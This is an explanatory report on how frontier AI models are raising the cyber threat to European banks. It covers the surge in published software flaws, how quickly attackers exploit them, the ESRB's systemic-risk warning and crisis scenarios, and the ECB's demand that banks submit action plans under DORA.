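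One such project, the widely used data transfer tool curl, has already received so many reports that since 26 October its maintainers have accepted those of low and medium severity only in public, Cornelißen reported. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below the "high" level. The maintainers hope that more people will help with the fixes, which is reasonable for flaws that do little harm alone. But public reports also let attackers read about most curl flaws before a patch exists, and a minor flaw may be what they need to complete a chain of flaws.

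### Has the wave of patches arrived?

The number of published software flaws rose sharply in 2026. Epoch AI counted 4,275 new CVE entries in January and 17,223 in November, a fourfold increase. The total for the first 11 months was about 106,000, compared with about 47,800 for all of 2025. Cornelißen found that two other trackers, which count somewhat differently, also put the total close to 100,000 by mid-November.

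Forecasters underestimated the rise even after they had seen it begin. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the body that manages internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, summarises a mid-year update by specialists at FIRST, an association of security response teams. They had raised their forecast for the year to about 66,000 CVEs, or publicly catalogued flaws, because the count was running more than 46% above their original forecast. The actual count passed 66,000 in September.

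AI is probably the main cause of the increase. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, attributes most of the new entries to AI-assisted searching. Some of the growth has other causes. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, according to the public tracker Zero Day Clock, and some issue them in large batches. Neither explains very well why the count quadrupled within a year, with most of the increase coming after April.

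Banks do not have to install a patch for every published flaw, however, because many entries concern software that no bank uses. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) looked at a group of organisations that had added more entries than expected by the end of April, and found that less than 1% of this new volume called for immediate action. It concluded that the number of entries does not measure the work they create.

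That was a fair conclusion in spring, but the later increase included flaws in software that large companies depend on. Epoch AI (2026) separately counted high- and critical-severity flaws from major software makers and open-source projects, including Microsoft, Oracle, Cisco and Linux. It found about 1,550 in June, more than three times the highest monthly figure before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Carrier Management (2026) reported that Oracle fixed a record 1,449 flaws in a single update in July. A bank can install one large update more easily than 1,449 separate ones, but it still has to test whether its systems work afterwards.

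VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme for Mythos, but only 126 had led to published CVE entries. By 9 November VulnCheck had counted 442, about 0.5% of the year's total. VulnCheck takes the small number as a sign of hype, and some of the findings may well turn out to be duplicates or harmless. Another possible reason is that people can't check and fix the findings fast enough, in which case many patches are still to come. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) identified human capacity as the constraint, since AI can find more flaws than analysts can verify, coordinate and patch.

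### Are attackers faster?

The published figures on time to exploit look contradictory, mostly because they measure different things.

| Source of the figure | Flaws covered | Period | Time to exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant | Exploited flaws, including zero-days | 2025 | Average of −7 days from the patch |
| VulnCheck | 495 flaws newly known to be exploited, of any age | First half of 2026 | Median of 80 days from publication |
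| Rapid7 | 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity | Third quarter of 2026 | Average of 3 days from disclosure |

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, measures the average time between a patch's release and the flaw's first exploitation. That average fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. It then fell to an estimated −7 days in 2025, so exploitation typically began a week before the patch. That was before Mythos, and Kutscher (2026) wrote in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. The time buffer had been shrinking for years, and frontier models had contributed little to the decline.

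VulnCheck's median is far longer because it includes old flaws. Nearly 30% of its 495 flaws were more than a year old when the first evidence of exploitation appeared. The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but this doesn't confirm the acceleration that the ESRB predicted, which concerns the first days and weeks after a patch. VulnCheck found no increase in early exploitation. Attackers exploited roughly 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, about as many as in its comparison figures for 2024 and 2025. The number of flaws added to its list of exploited ones was only 1.4% of the number published in the same period. Flaws found with AI were no more likely to be exploited than others, as attackers had used 14 of the 1,061 that VulnCheck could identify (1.3%).

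This is good evidence against the most alarming predictions, though it covers less than three months after the announcement of Mythos Preview. Attackers also sometimes start using a flaw long after it is published, so the count for early 2026 will grow.

Later figures are less reassuring. Google counted an average of 18 newly exploited flaws a month between January and August 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025. Zero-days rose from 8 to 11 a month. The rest, which were already public when attackers first used them, rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. That increase is what one would expect if attackers were using AI to study patches. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation, but it said only that attackers might find studying patches easier than looking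 for new zero-days.

*Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the same research, described a flaw in BeyondTrust software that security researchers' AI agent had found on its own. The researchers disclosed the flaw in the normal way. Within four days of disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers using it, and five more followed within the week. A bank that took 14 days to deploy the patch would have been exposed to all six groups.

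Rapid7, another security company, found the shortest delays since Mythos. Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that figure from the company's third-quarter data. Attackers could exploit 34 of the 43 flaws without a password or any action by a user. Yet Rapid7's Christiaan Beek said that an explosion in AI-driven exploitation "hasn't materialized", and only 8% of the threat reports the company tracked described attackers using AI. The true share may be higher, because attackers who build exploits with AI on their own computers leave little evidence of it on the victim's systems.

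Faster patching would stop only some attacks. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, exploiting software flaws was the most common way for attackers to get in, but it accounted for only 32% of break-ins. Another 11% began with voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving them access.

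## How could cyberattacks turn into a financial crisis?

A cyberattack on one bank mostly harms that bank. It becomes a financial crisis if the disruption spreads so far that people and companies can no longer pay, borrow or trade as usual. This danger is called systemic risk. Cyberattacks on banks have so far not come close to causing a crisis, but in 2026 the EU's risk watchdog concluded that frontier AI models had made a crisis more likely. AI makes it easier to attack many banks at once, and those banks share much of their technology.

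### The ESRB's warning

The General Board of the ESRB adopted the warning (ESRB/2026/3) on 25 June 2026, and the ESRB published it on 7 July. Christine Lagarde, the president of the ECB, chairs the board, which includes the heads of the EU's central banks and supervisory authorities. The ESRB announced with the warning that the board had also raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June.

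The warning describes frontier AI models as a source of systemic risk. The ESRB wrote that if many institutions get into trouble at once, systemic cyber risk could rise permanently, and that no fully effective framework exists for reducing it. It also expects a "transitional period" of high risk, which should ease over the next few years as defences improve. These two statements are consistent only if the permanent increase depends on something going badly wrong during the transition.

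EU law gives the ESRB two main instruments, warnings and recommendations. Authorities that receive a recommendation must report what they have done about it or justify doing nothing. A warning creates no such duty, and the ESRB can't give orders to banks or fine them. This is why the July document says what authorities "should" do but sets them no deadline. The only deadline in the document is 31 October, which the ECB set for banks and the ESRB cites as an example of what authorities are already doing.

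The warning still carries some weight, because many General Board members run the authorities that are supposed to act on it. The ESRB also promised to reassess the threat every quarter and to consider further action if needed, possibly including a recommendation. A 2021 recommendation led to a framework for Europe's financial authorities to exchange information and coordinate their response to a major cross-border cyber incident.

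In November, Lagarde called AI-amplified cyber threats her biggest immediate concern for global finance, according to EconoTimes' *Lagarde Says AI-Amplified Cyber Threat Is Her Biggest Concern for Finance* (2026). This is much closer to a ranking than anything in Buch's letter, but she said it more than three months after the Realtid headline, and it is one official's view, not an estimate of losses.

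### Many banks at once

In its July note, the ESRB calls risk "systematic" when attackers hit many institutions independently, and "systemic" when those attacks together do enough harm to impair the financial system. If ten different gangs each took down a different bank's mobile app in one week, the problem would be systematic. It would become systemic if, for example, so many banks were unable to send payments that healthy companies could not pay their staff. Investors use "systematic risk" differently, to mean the part of market risk that they can't remove by spreading their money.

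According to the ESRB, financial stability has relied on cyberattacks rarely succeeding and rarely overlapping. Overlap matters because other banks can usually limit the harm from one bank's outage. If one bank goes offline for three days, its customers can often use an account elsewhere, and the banks it owes money to can wait or borrow. This gets harder with each additional bank that is offline at the same time.

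As attacks become more frequent, overlapping outages increase much faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the ECB's 110 banks suffers one crippling attack every ten years and takes three days to recover. If the attacks are unrelated, three or more banks will be down together on about one day every 24 years. If attacks become ten times as frequent, that rises to about 23 days a year, more than 500 times as often.

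The ESRB gives no figures, but it expects a persistently higher level of disruption, which the financial system might at some point be unable to absorb. Three small banks going down together would probably not matter much, but three of the largest might.

### One flaw, many banks

The calculation assumed that attacks on different banks are independent, but banks run much of the same software and rely on the same cloud companies and open-source components. If attackers disable a supplier that serves 30 of the 110 banks, all 30 may go down on the same day, even if such attacks are rare.

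Attackers can find a flaw in a widely used product and break into each bank that runs it, one after another. AI agents could let them do this almost simultaneously. Attackers can also break into the product's supplier or open-source project and reach its users from there, for example by hiding malicious code in an update. The ESRB notes that the damage in that case would depend on the supplier's market share.

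The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, also warns about heavy reliance on a few outside providers. Journal du Net's *La BCE plaide pour une coopération accrue face aux cyberattaques* (2026) reports that the ECB particularly had in mind a few US companies that supply critical IT services to euro area banks. Boris Vujčić, who succeeded de Guindos as ECB vice-president, told a Frankfurt conference that this concentration and the rapid progress of AI models posed systemic risks, according to Trend's *EZB-Vize warnt vor wachsenden Cyberrisiken durch KI* (2026).

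A careful bank can only partly reduce this risk, because it can choose its suppliers but may not know who supplies them. DORA requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, which should help supervisors see where many firms depend on the same one. However, the ESRB points out that some firms are exempt and that the registers might not capture open-source components or suppliers further down the chain. Supervisors could therefore fail to notice that many banks depend on the same little-known program until it is attacked.

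Software makers will face stricter EU rules of their own, including a duty to deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's life, but these do not fully apply until December 2027. *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported on 3 December that authorities were facing calls to move faster by developing "quick and dirty" answers and acting on poor patching by big technology companies.

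### When payments stop

The ESRB considers payment, clearing and settlement systems particularly vulnerable to systemic stress because they have no ready substitute. Payment systems carry money between banks. After a trade in shares or bonds, clearing establishes who owes what to whom, and settlement exchanges the securities for money. If a settlement system fails, there is often no second one to switch to.

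A payment system failure can hurt banks that no attacker has touched. Suppose bank A expects €500 million from bank B at noon and plans to use it to pay bank C at two o'clock. If the payment system fails at eleven, A has enough money on paper but can't pay C, which may already have promised the money to someone else. No bank has made a loss yet, but they now have to find cash elsewhere or miss payments of their own. If they don't know how long the failure will last, they will probably hold on to their cash, which makes the shortage worse.

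Central banks can lend to solvent banks in this position, and that may be enough if the system comes back the same day. Lending helps much less if the payment system is down and the central bank can't deliver the money. Tampering with records would be worse, since banks would first have to work out who owes what.

The response to an attack can also interrupt payments. A bank that finds intruders in its network can investigate while they are still inside, or it can let software shut down the affected systems immediately. The ESRB mentions this dilemma in a footnote, noting that an automated response risks interrupting services. Other banks might also cut their connections to the victim until they are sure it is safe to reconnect. Each decision is sensible for the bank that makes it, but together they could stop more payments than the attackers did.

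Shared technology adds to this danger. At worst, it could let a single attack spread through payment, settlement or securities systems, according to the Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Working together against new AI enhanced cyber threats*.

### Loss of confidence

A bank run starts when enough customers fear that they won't get their money back in time, or at all. A cyberattack can cause that fear even if the bank loses little money, especially if customers can't see their balances. The ESRB thinks that repeated or simultaneous disruptions could create an impression of fragility even if they are temporary, and that people might then respond irrationally by moving their money to places they consider safer, including other countries.

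EU deposit insurance covers up to €100,000 per person and bank if the bank fails, but it doesn't help someone who can't pay rent because a cyberattack has kept their bank offline for four days. Opening an account at a second bank would therefore be a reasonable precaution. If a million customers of small banks did this and moved their savings, the small banks would lose a cheap source of funding.

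The ESRB also describes a slower process in which cyberattacks weaken banks without causing a run. Banks would keep spending more on security and on cleaning up after attacks, leaving less for their actual business. This would make them less profitable, and so less able to cope with a recession or a wave of bad loans. The process could also make foreign investors doubt the EU's defences, which would raise funding costs.

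### Three invented crises

The ESRB note ends with three hypothetical scenarios, in order of severity.

In the mildest scenario, criminal gangs get hold of frontier AI models and use them to attack smaller banks, crypto firms and other non-bank financial companies. They choose these targets because their defences are weak and their money is easy to move. Most of the banks lose little, but one ends up in resolution, the EU procedure for dealing with a failing bank. Some crypto firms go bankrupt. Worried customers then move their deposits from small banks to large ones, and rating agencies downgrade the small banks, which raises their borrowing costs. The financial system as a whole keeps working.

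The second scenario is about spying. A few powerful states keep the best models to themselves, and within three months their intelligence agencies have infiltrated most large EU banks and financial authorities. The banks notice anomalies but generally attribute them to system noise. The ECB sees more sophisticated attacks but remains convinced that none has succeeded. Over the following years, foreign competitors use the stolen information to win business from EU banks. Payments never stop and no bank fails, so this is hardly a financial crisis, and it's debatable whether it is worse than the first scenario.

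Only the third scenario clearly becomes a financial crisis. A hostile state obtains a frontier model, and Western intelligence services wrongly expect it to attack mainly military, energy and water targets. The state instead breaks into payment, clearing and settlement systems and prepares to disable them all at once. When it fears that the model will become public, it attacks early and floods the EU with disinformation to frighten people. It also leaks the model to criminals and activists, who join the attack. The operators' backup arrangements can't cope with so many simultaneous failures, and the financial sector suffers severe and lasting damage.

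Cyberattacks combined with disinformation were a concern before Mythos. Officials call such campaigns hybrid threats. Tuominen (2025), a member of the ECB's Supervisory Board, addressed them in November 2025 in *Improving banks’ resilience to hybrid threats*.

The ESRB says the scenarios are not predictions and did not assign them probabilities. They are useful because they show which links a crisis would depend on. In the third scenario, the attack would do far less damage if the operators quickly shared signs of an intrusion or if their backups could survive a synchronised attack. A supervisor could use the scenario to ask each operator how long it could keep operating.

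The ESRB assumed that backups would fail, so its scenarios can't show that they would, or that such a crisis is likely. In all three scenarios, it also assumed that European defenders lack AI models as good as the attackers'. If defenders have such models, the outcomes should be milder.

### The ECB's analysis

The ECB published more evidence on 16 November in a special feature of its *Financial Stability Review*. *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus* (Gardó, Klaus, Pistorius and Wendelborn, 2026) examines how recent advances in AI affect cyberattacks, banks' defences and the risk of wider financial disruption.

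According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), cheap AI agents make it easier to launch attacks, while defenders have to pay for the most advanced models, follow rules on how they use them and take decisions more slowly because of regulation. This could put defenders at a disadvantage, at least in the near term. Even a bank with strong security remains exposed through its suppliers, so an incident outside banking could turn into a financial one.

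The four compared the prices and cybersecurity benchmark scores of AI models, using data from 11 November, to show how quickly attack skills spread. Chinese models had matched Mythos on simpler tests four months after its release in April. They generally cost much less than US models, and users can often download and modify them. Only the most advanced models could handle harder tests. US models usually led, Chinese ones tended to catch up within months, and European ones improved more slowly.

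This is good evidence that moderately difficult attacks are becoming cheap, but weaker evidence about the attacks that would worry the ESRB most, since breaking into several payment systems at once would presumably resemble the harder tests. If the pattern continues, though, cheap models will soon pass some of those tests too.

The data on actual attacks are weaker. They come from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents, which records publicly reported attacks that have a political dimension or involve critical infrastructure. Recorded attacks have risen, but the repository broadened its criteria in February 2023, which may explain part of the increase. Recent figures are also incomplete because reports arrive late. The repository leaves out many ransomware attacks by criminals who only want money, and these are a large part of what banks have to defend against.

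Gardó and colleagues identified interrupted operations, financial links between institutions and lost confidence as three ways an attack can spread. These closely match the ESRB's channels, but neither the benchmark scores nor the incident counts measure any of them. To estimate how far a failure would spread, researchers would need to know which banks share which suppliers and how much banks owe one another on a given day. They could then simulate the loss of one supplier or payment system and calculate which banks would run out of cash. The special feature has much stronger evidence that attacks are getting easier than that they could bring down the financial system.

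Under the policy proposals, banks, AI developers, cybersecurity companies and regulators should coordinate protection, improve oversight and fix weaknesses that could affect the whole system. The ESRB also concluded that institutions can't solve the problem individually, which follows fairly directly from their reliance on shared suppliers.

### Why have attacks stayed local?

The ESRB acknowledges that most cyber incidents in finance have affected only the institution concerned. The ransomware attack on the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China disrupted trades in US government bonds, but the market kept working.

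In a more recent case, in November 2026, hackers entered the systems of the French banking group Crédit Mutuel Arkéa through an outside provider's platform. They used the group's own accounts to transfer money to other banks, where they could have converted it into cryptocurrency. The attack targeted about €100 million, according to Xinhua's *Un groupe bancaire victime d'une cyberattaque impliquant environ 100 millions d'euros* (2026), but customers noticed only some delayed transfers. Crédit Mutuel Arkéa (2026) said that it had contained the incident and that clients' assets were unaffected. The case shows that attackers do get in through suppliers and that a bank can stop them before the trouble spreads. Xinhua's report does not mention AI.

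The 2024 CrowdStrike outage is a better test of whether a shared supplier can cause a financial crisis, because it hit so many companies at once. No crisis followed, but CrowdStrike was doing everything it could to help its customers recover, whereas an attacker would have picked the worst possible moment and tried to obstruct the repairs. In 2020, the ESRB named malicious intent, along with speed and scale, as a factor that could make cyber incidents spread.

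There are good reasons to expect attacks to stay local. Most criminals want money, and they need working banks to move it. Banks can usually restore their systems within days, so the damage tends to be shorter-lived than losses from bad loans. Euro area banks also have plenty of cash and capital to get through a short disruption. In his foreword to the *Financial Stability Review*, Vujčić described them as strongly positioned to absorb shocks, but he was writing about shocks in general, and capital can't get a failed payment system running again.

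The lack of a cyber-driven financial crisis so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even if the chance of one were 3% a year, twenty years without a crisis would be more likely than not. Most of the record also predates frontier AI models. Attacks seldom overlapped then, partly because few groups could carry out sophisticated ones.

The attackers' motives may change as well. Journal du Net quoted Vujčić as saying at a press conference on 18 November that new AI models increase hacking capabilities "including for actors that are not states". He argued that geopolitical considerations can hold states back. A state that brings down Europe's payment systems risks retaliation and may damage its own banks, which trade with European ones. A small group that is hard to trace has less to fear. It might also cause a crisis unintentionally, since a gang that disables a supplier to extort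 money may not know how many banks depend on that supplier.

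## What must banks do, and what happens if they fall short?

By 31 October 2026, every significant institution had to send its Joint Supervisory Team a plan for dealing with faster cyberattacks. Buch created no new legal duties in her letter and did not threaten penalties, so a bank with a weak plan could at first expect little more than difficult questions from supervisors. If the bank kept neglecting the problems, the ECB could order it to fix them and charge it for each day of delay, though by mid-2025 the ECB had made little use of such charges.

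### The action plan

Buch told banks to draw up a plan setting out concrete measures to strengthen their controls, the resources for them, the people responsible and a timeline. The plan could build on a bank's existing cyber strategy, but it had to cover longer-term work as well as urgent repairs.

She set no targets, such as a maximum number of days for installing a patch or a minimum budget. Each bank proposes its own, and its JST discusses them with the bank and monitors progress. This is sensible because the banks differ so much. A bank normally counts as significant once its assets exceed €30 billion, according to the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision*, and the largest are many times that size. But a bank can pick targets it will easily meet. The ECB said it would compare all the plans and share its conclusions with the banks. The comparison should make the least ambitious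 plans easier to spot.

The main responsibility lies with each bank's management body, roughly its board. Buch wants boards to check whether the bank has enough money, staff and tools to patch faster, and to update their limits on how much risk they accept. For example, a board might require critical flaws on internet-facing systems to be fixed within three days, and ask for a report whenever one is not.

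An annex lists six areas that each plan should cover. The actions Buch suggested within each area are only "for consideration", so a bank can choose others.

Four of the areas are for the short term. Banks should start with the systems that outsiders can reach. To do this, they need a full list of their hardware and software, including open-source components. When somebody publishes a flaw in an obscure open-source program, a bank can use the list to look up which of its systems contain that program, rather than having to search for them while attackers do the same.

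Banks should prepare for larger and more frequent batches of patches, with enough staff to handle them and supplier contracts that allow for urgent fixes. For detection, Buch suggested monitoring access logs and network traffic more closely, which might reveal an employee's account copying thousands of files at three in the morning, for example. The last short-term area covers governance, training and suppliers. One suggested action is to find out whether suppliers are ready for flaws and patches that arrive faster.

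The other two areas involve slower, structural work. Banks should add layers of defence and modernise old systems, for example by dividing their networks into segments so that an intruder in one can't easily reach the next. Buch also recommended "zero trust", in which the bank keeps checking every user, device and program, even inside its own network. This matters because some AI models can move from machine to machine on their own, as they did in AISI's simulations.

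Finally, banks should improve how they recover from attacks and how they share information about them. They could rehearse an attack that uses a zero-day to break into many systems at once, and test whether they can restore those systems from backups. Sharing details of new flaws and attacks can also warn other banks before the same attackers reach them.

Only faster patching directly shortens the time a bank is exposed to a known flaw. Most of the other work is meant to give attackers fewer ways in or limit the damage they can do once inside.

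### What changes in law

Buch based her demands on DORA, which the European Union adopted in December 2022 and which has applied since January 2025. DORA rarely specifies how fast a bank must act on a flaw. It requires "reliable" technology and security measures that suit the bank's size and risks, and the measures a bank needs can change when attackers get faster. In 2025, supervisors may have accepted a bank taking 14 days to install a critical patch, but they could reasonably object now.

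The letter therefore matters even though it contains no new rules. In its client briefing *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), the law firm A&O Shearman calls the letter a "material escalation" of what supervisors expect. The firm advises banks that their arrangements must work in practice, not just comply on paper.

A letter to chief executives is not a formal decision, but a bank that ignored it would struggle to justify doing so. DORA requires banks to give supervisors complete and up-to-date information about their technology risks on request, and to review how they manage those risks after supervisory instructions.

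Four groups of DORA duties stand behind the plans.

Under DORA, a bank's board is ultimately responsible for managing technology risk. It approves the strategy and the budget, and must keep its own knowledge up to date. The bank must keep inventories of its systems and assess the risks of old ones at least once a year. It must also be able to cut network connections instantly to stop trouble from spreading. More detailed rules, which Advisera's *Article 10* reproduces, require automated vulnerability scans, with a frequency based on each system's importance and risk. DORA also requires the bank to record, test, assess and approve every change to its systems, including patches.

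**Reporting incidents.** The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines for reporting major incidents. If a bank notices an intrusion at 9:00 on a Saturday and classifies it as a major incident at 15:00, it must notify its national authority within four hours of classifying it, by 19:00. The authority must then immediately inform the ECB. Banks get no extension for weekends. A fuller interim report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report, with causes and costs, is due within a month of the latest interim report.

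A bank must normally send the first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident. If it takes longer than that to classify the incident as major, it has four hours from the classification. An AI model took over AISI's hardest simulated network in just over five hours, so a fast attack could be over before supervisors hear of it.

Banks can also choose to report serious threats that have not caused a major incident. If a bank repels a new kind of attack and doesn't report it, supervisors may not learn of the method until it succeeds against another bank. The Commission must review this voluntary arrangement by January 2028.

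Banks must test all systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. Banks that supervisors select must also have specialists attack their live systems as a real intruder would, at least every three years. Significant institutions must use outside testers for these attacks. Three years is a long interval when attack tools improve within months, but supervisors can require a bank to test more often.

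A bank stays fully responsible for work it outsources to suppliers. For important services, its contracts must give it the right to inspect the supplier and must require the supplier to take part in the staged attacks. The bank also needs a tested plan for leaving the supplier without interrupting its own business.

### From questions to penalties

The letter provides only for dialogue and monitoring by the Joint Supervisory Team (JST) if a bank falls short. The ECB has stronger powers, which Buch did not mention.

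| Step | When the ECB can take it | Limit | In the letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and monitoring | At any time | None | Yes |
| Extra capital or other binding measures | After a supervisory review finds weaknesses | Depends on the measure | No |
| Periodic penalty payments | While a bank continues to breach an ECB decision or regulation | 5% of average daily turnover per day, for up to six months | No |
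| Fine | After a breach of an ECB decision, an ECB regulation or directly applicable EU law | 10% of annual turnover, or twice the profit gained or loss avoided | No |

The reviews in the second row include the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP), the yearly assessment in which supervisors score each bank's risks. Holding more capital is expensive, which gives a bank an incentive to fix its flaws, but the capital itself doesn't fix them. An order to fix a specific weakness by a set date would be more direct.

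Periodic penalty payments are meant to make a bank obey such an order. In his slides *ECB's enforcement framework* (2025), which gave his personal views, senior ECB lawyer Roberto Ugena considered them particularly useful against banks that fail to submit information or to correct weak risk controls by an agreed deadline. Banks could fail in either way with their action plans.

A hypothetical bank with an annual turnover of €10 billion has an average daily turnover of about €27 million, so the maximum payment would be about €1.4 million a day, or roughly €250 million over six months. The maximum fine would be €1 billion, or twice the bank's gain from the breach if that is higher.

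Actual penalties have been far smaller. Ugena counted 182 by the end of 2024, including those from national authorities. About 77% were financial, and these came to around €27.9 million, or about €200,000 each. Many of the cases had nothing to do with technology, so they are a poor guide to how much the ECB would fine a bank for neglecting its network, but they don't suggest that the ECB is quick to fine banks.

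A weak plan would not lead straight to a penalty. The plan is the bank's own document, so missing a date in it doesn't in itself breach an ECB decision. The ECB would normally have to hear the bank, issue a binding decision requiring the missing work, and wait for the bank to miss the new deadline before it could impose periodic penalty payments. If the weakness already breached a directly applicable law such as DORA, the ECB could fine the bank without that decision, but it would first have to investigate and hear the bank's defence.

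The ECB's handling of climate risk shows how long this can take. It began discussing the subject with banks in 2019. Some still failed to assess properly how climate and environmental risks might affect them, so the ECB issued them binding decisions under threat of periodic penalty payments. A delay of years may be acceptable for a risk that builds up slowly, but it would be far too long for an unpatched payment system. Ugena argued for using the penalty payments more actively because timely repairs matter.

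The ECB also can't punish a negligent director directly. According to the ECB's *Sanctions*, it has to ask a national authority to penalize individuals. Enforcing the board responsibility that Buch emphasizes therefore depends partly on national authorities.

### Relief for banks

Banks needed the same specialists to write the plans, answer supervisors' questions and keep attackers out. Buch postponed the annual IT Risk Questionnaire to February 2027, and Computer Weekly's *European Central Bank demands AI security 'action plan'* (2026) presented the delay as recognition of how hard the plans would be to prepare.

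The extra five months mean the questionnaire no longer clashes with the October deadline, but banks still have to complete it while they should be carrying out their plans.

The case-by-case relief could extend to on-site inspections and other detailed reviews. A bank might also get more time to act on some earlier recommendations, especially those outside the six areas. For example, if inspectors had criticised both its record-keeping for IT projects and its patching, it could ask to postpone work on the records. The patching would have to come first, because Buch wanted banks to address open findings in the focus areas without delay.

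This is probably more valuable than the postponed questionnaire, but a bank has to negotiate it with its Joint Supervisory Team. A bank with many old findings on patching and monitoring would get the least relief, even though it might have the most work to do.

### The European Supervisory Authorities and critical suppliers

The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) are three EU agencies that coordinate the supervision of banking, insurance and pensions, and securities markets. On 7 July, the ESAs (2026) backed the ESRB's warning and promised to work with national supervisors on clearer expectations. They followed up on 31 July with *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026).

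This statement applies to financial firms generally, including insurers, investment firms and small banks. It groups measures into prevention, detection and management, gives 16 examples in an annex, and overlaps heavily with Buch's list. It adds that firms should keep their own source code confidential, because an AI model can search leaked code for flaws. The ESAs did not ask firms to submit a plan. They stressed that the annex was neither a checklist nor a source of new requirements, and that firms should adapt the measures to their size and risks.

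Smaller banks may still face demands like the ECB's. The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) cited Buch's letter and noted that other supervisors might set expectations in line with it. A&O Shearman expected national supervisors, including Germany's BaFin, to issue similar demands to the banks they supervise directly.

The ESAs can also deal directly with critical technology suppliers, which the ECB can't do through a letter to banks. Under DORA, they designate and oversee the suppliers whose failure could do the most harm to the financial sector. They can demand documents, inspect suppliers and recommend changes, including to how a supplier rolls out patches. By the end of July, the ESAs had asked critical suppliers how they were handling the new AI models and had used the answers in planning their oversight for 2027.

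The ESAs have limited power over these suppliers. They can impose periodic penalties on a supplier that withholds documents or resists an inspection, but not on one that merely rejects a recommendation. The penalties can reach 1% of the supplier's average daily worldwide turnover and run for up to six months. If the ESAs told a cloud company to patch its systems faster and it refused, it would have to explain itself within 60 days, and the ESAs could name it publicly if the explanation was poor.

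As a last resort, supervisors could order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. But banks can't move critical systems to another cloud company quickly, and a rushed move could cause the disruption it was meant to prevent. The threat is most credible against suppliers that banks could easily replace, which are less likely to be critical.

Suppliers based outside the EU are also harder to supervise. A critical supplier from outside the EU must set up a subsidiary there within 12 months of being designated critical, or financial firms are barred from using it. The ESAs can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents and the local authorities don't object. They therefore depend partly on the cooperation of the US companies that the ECB is worried about.

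### The UK's joint statement

UK authorities issued a joint statement on 15 May (Baker McKenzie, *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI*, 2026), more than seven weeks before Buch's letter. The statement came from the Bank of England, the finance ministry (HM Treasury) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms.

The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury wrote that current frontier models already outperformed a skilled practitioner, working faster, on a larger scale and at a lower cost. Their advice on governance, patching, suppliers, protection and recovery is close to the ECB's. They also suggested that firms consider whether they have appropriate insurance, which Buch did not mention.

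The main difference is that UK firms did not have to submit anything. The authorities said they intended only to bring together existing expectations. Baker McKenzie nevertheless read the statement as a clear signal of how the FCA expects firms to apply its rules. Buch listed the statement among her references, so she knew of the UK's approach when she asked for plans by a fixed date. A deadline makes it harder for a busy board to put the subject off, and supervisors can compare the 110 plans. The UK approach creates less paperwork but makes it harder to tell which firms have done nothing.

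Buch wrote only to banks, but the UK statement also covers financial market infrastructures, such as payment and clearing systems. DORA applies to clearing houses and securities depositories, but not to payment system operators as such; central banks oversee those separately. The ESRB considers payment systems especially vulnerable to systemic stress, so even excellent plans from all 110 banks would not address an important part of the risk.

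### Time, cost and feasibility

No bank's own public objection to the letter has surfaced. The briefings from law firms do, however, show where banks could expect trouble.

The October deadline looks demanding but fair, except perhaps for banks that had fallen behind on their existing duties under DORA. Banks had less than four months, including the summer holidays, to find their weaknesses, agree on a budget and prepare a plan, and A&O Shearman urged them to start at once. But Buch asked only for a plan by October, not finished repairs, and banks could set their own timelines. Most of the work concerned duties they already had under DORA, and supervisors had been questioning them about Mythos since spring.

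The ECB's timetable clashed with the EU's work on access to AI models. Buch wanted banks to use AI in their defences, but EU authorities were still working on access to the strongest models. Linklaters (2026) reported in July that the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, planned to develop guidance by the fourth quarter on how AI companies could grant access to European organisations. Banks may therefore have had to plan for tools without knowing whether they could get them. They could revise the plans later, and Linklaters warned them not to treat the response to frontier models as a one-off exercise.

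Cost is a bigger problem for smaller banks. A bank with €30 billion in assets may run many of the same kinds of system as a much larger one, with far fewer people to maintain them. DORA lets banks adapt its requirements to their size and risks. Buch also accepted that some old systems can't feasibly be replaced, and that banks can protect these with additional controls instead. That helps with the cost of modernisation, but less with patching, because attackers don't give small banks more time. The UK authorities warned that firms that had underinvested in basic security would become progressively more exposed, so banks that delay the spending may end up paying more.

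The objection that banks can't patch much faster without breaking something is harder to answer. Buch called for change procedures that allow rapid repairs "while maintaining operational stability", which states the goal but not how to reach it. The ESAs were more specific. They suggested automating patches for high-risk systems first, with clear criteria for which patches qualify, automated tests and a way to undo a patch that fails. They also suggested extending this to backup systems over time.

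That works well for systems that a bank can test automatically and restore within minutes, but less well for a decades-old payment system that few employees still understand. In that case, the bank would do better to restrict access to the system and watch it closely while people test the patch.

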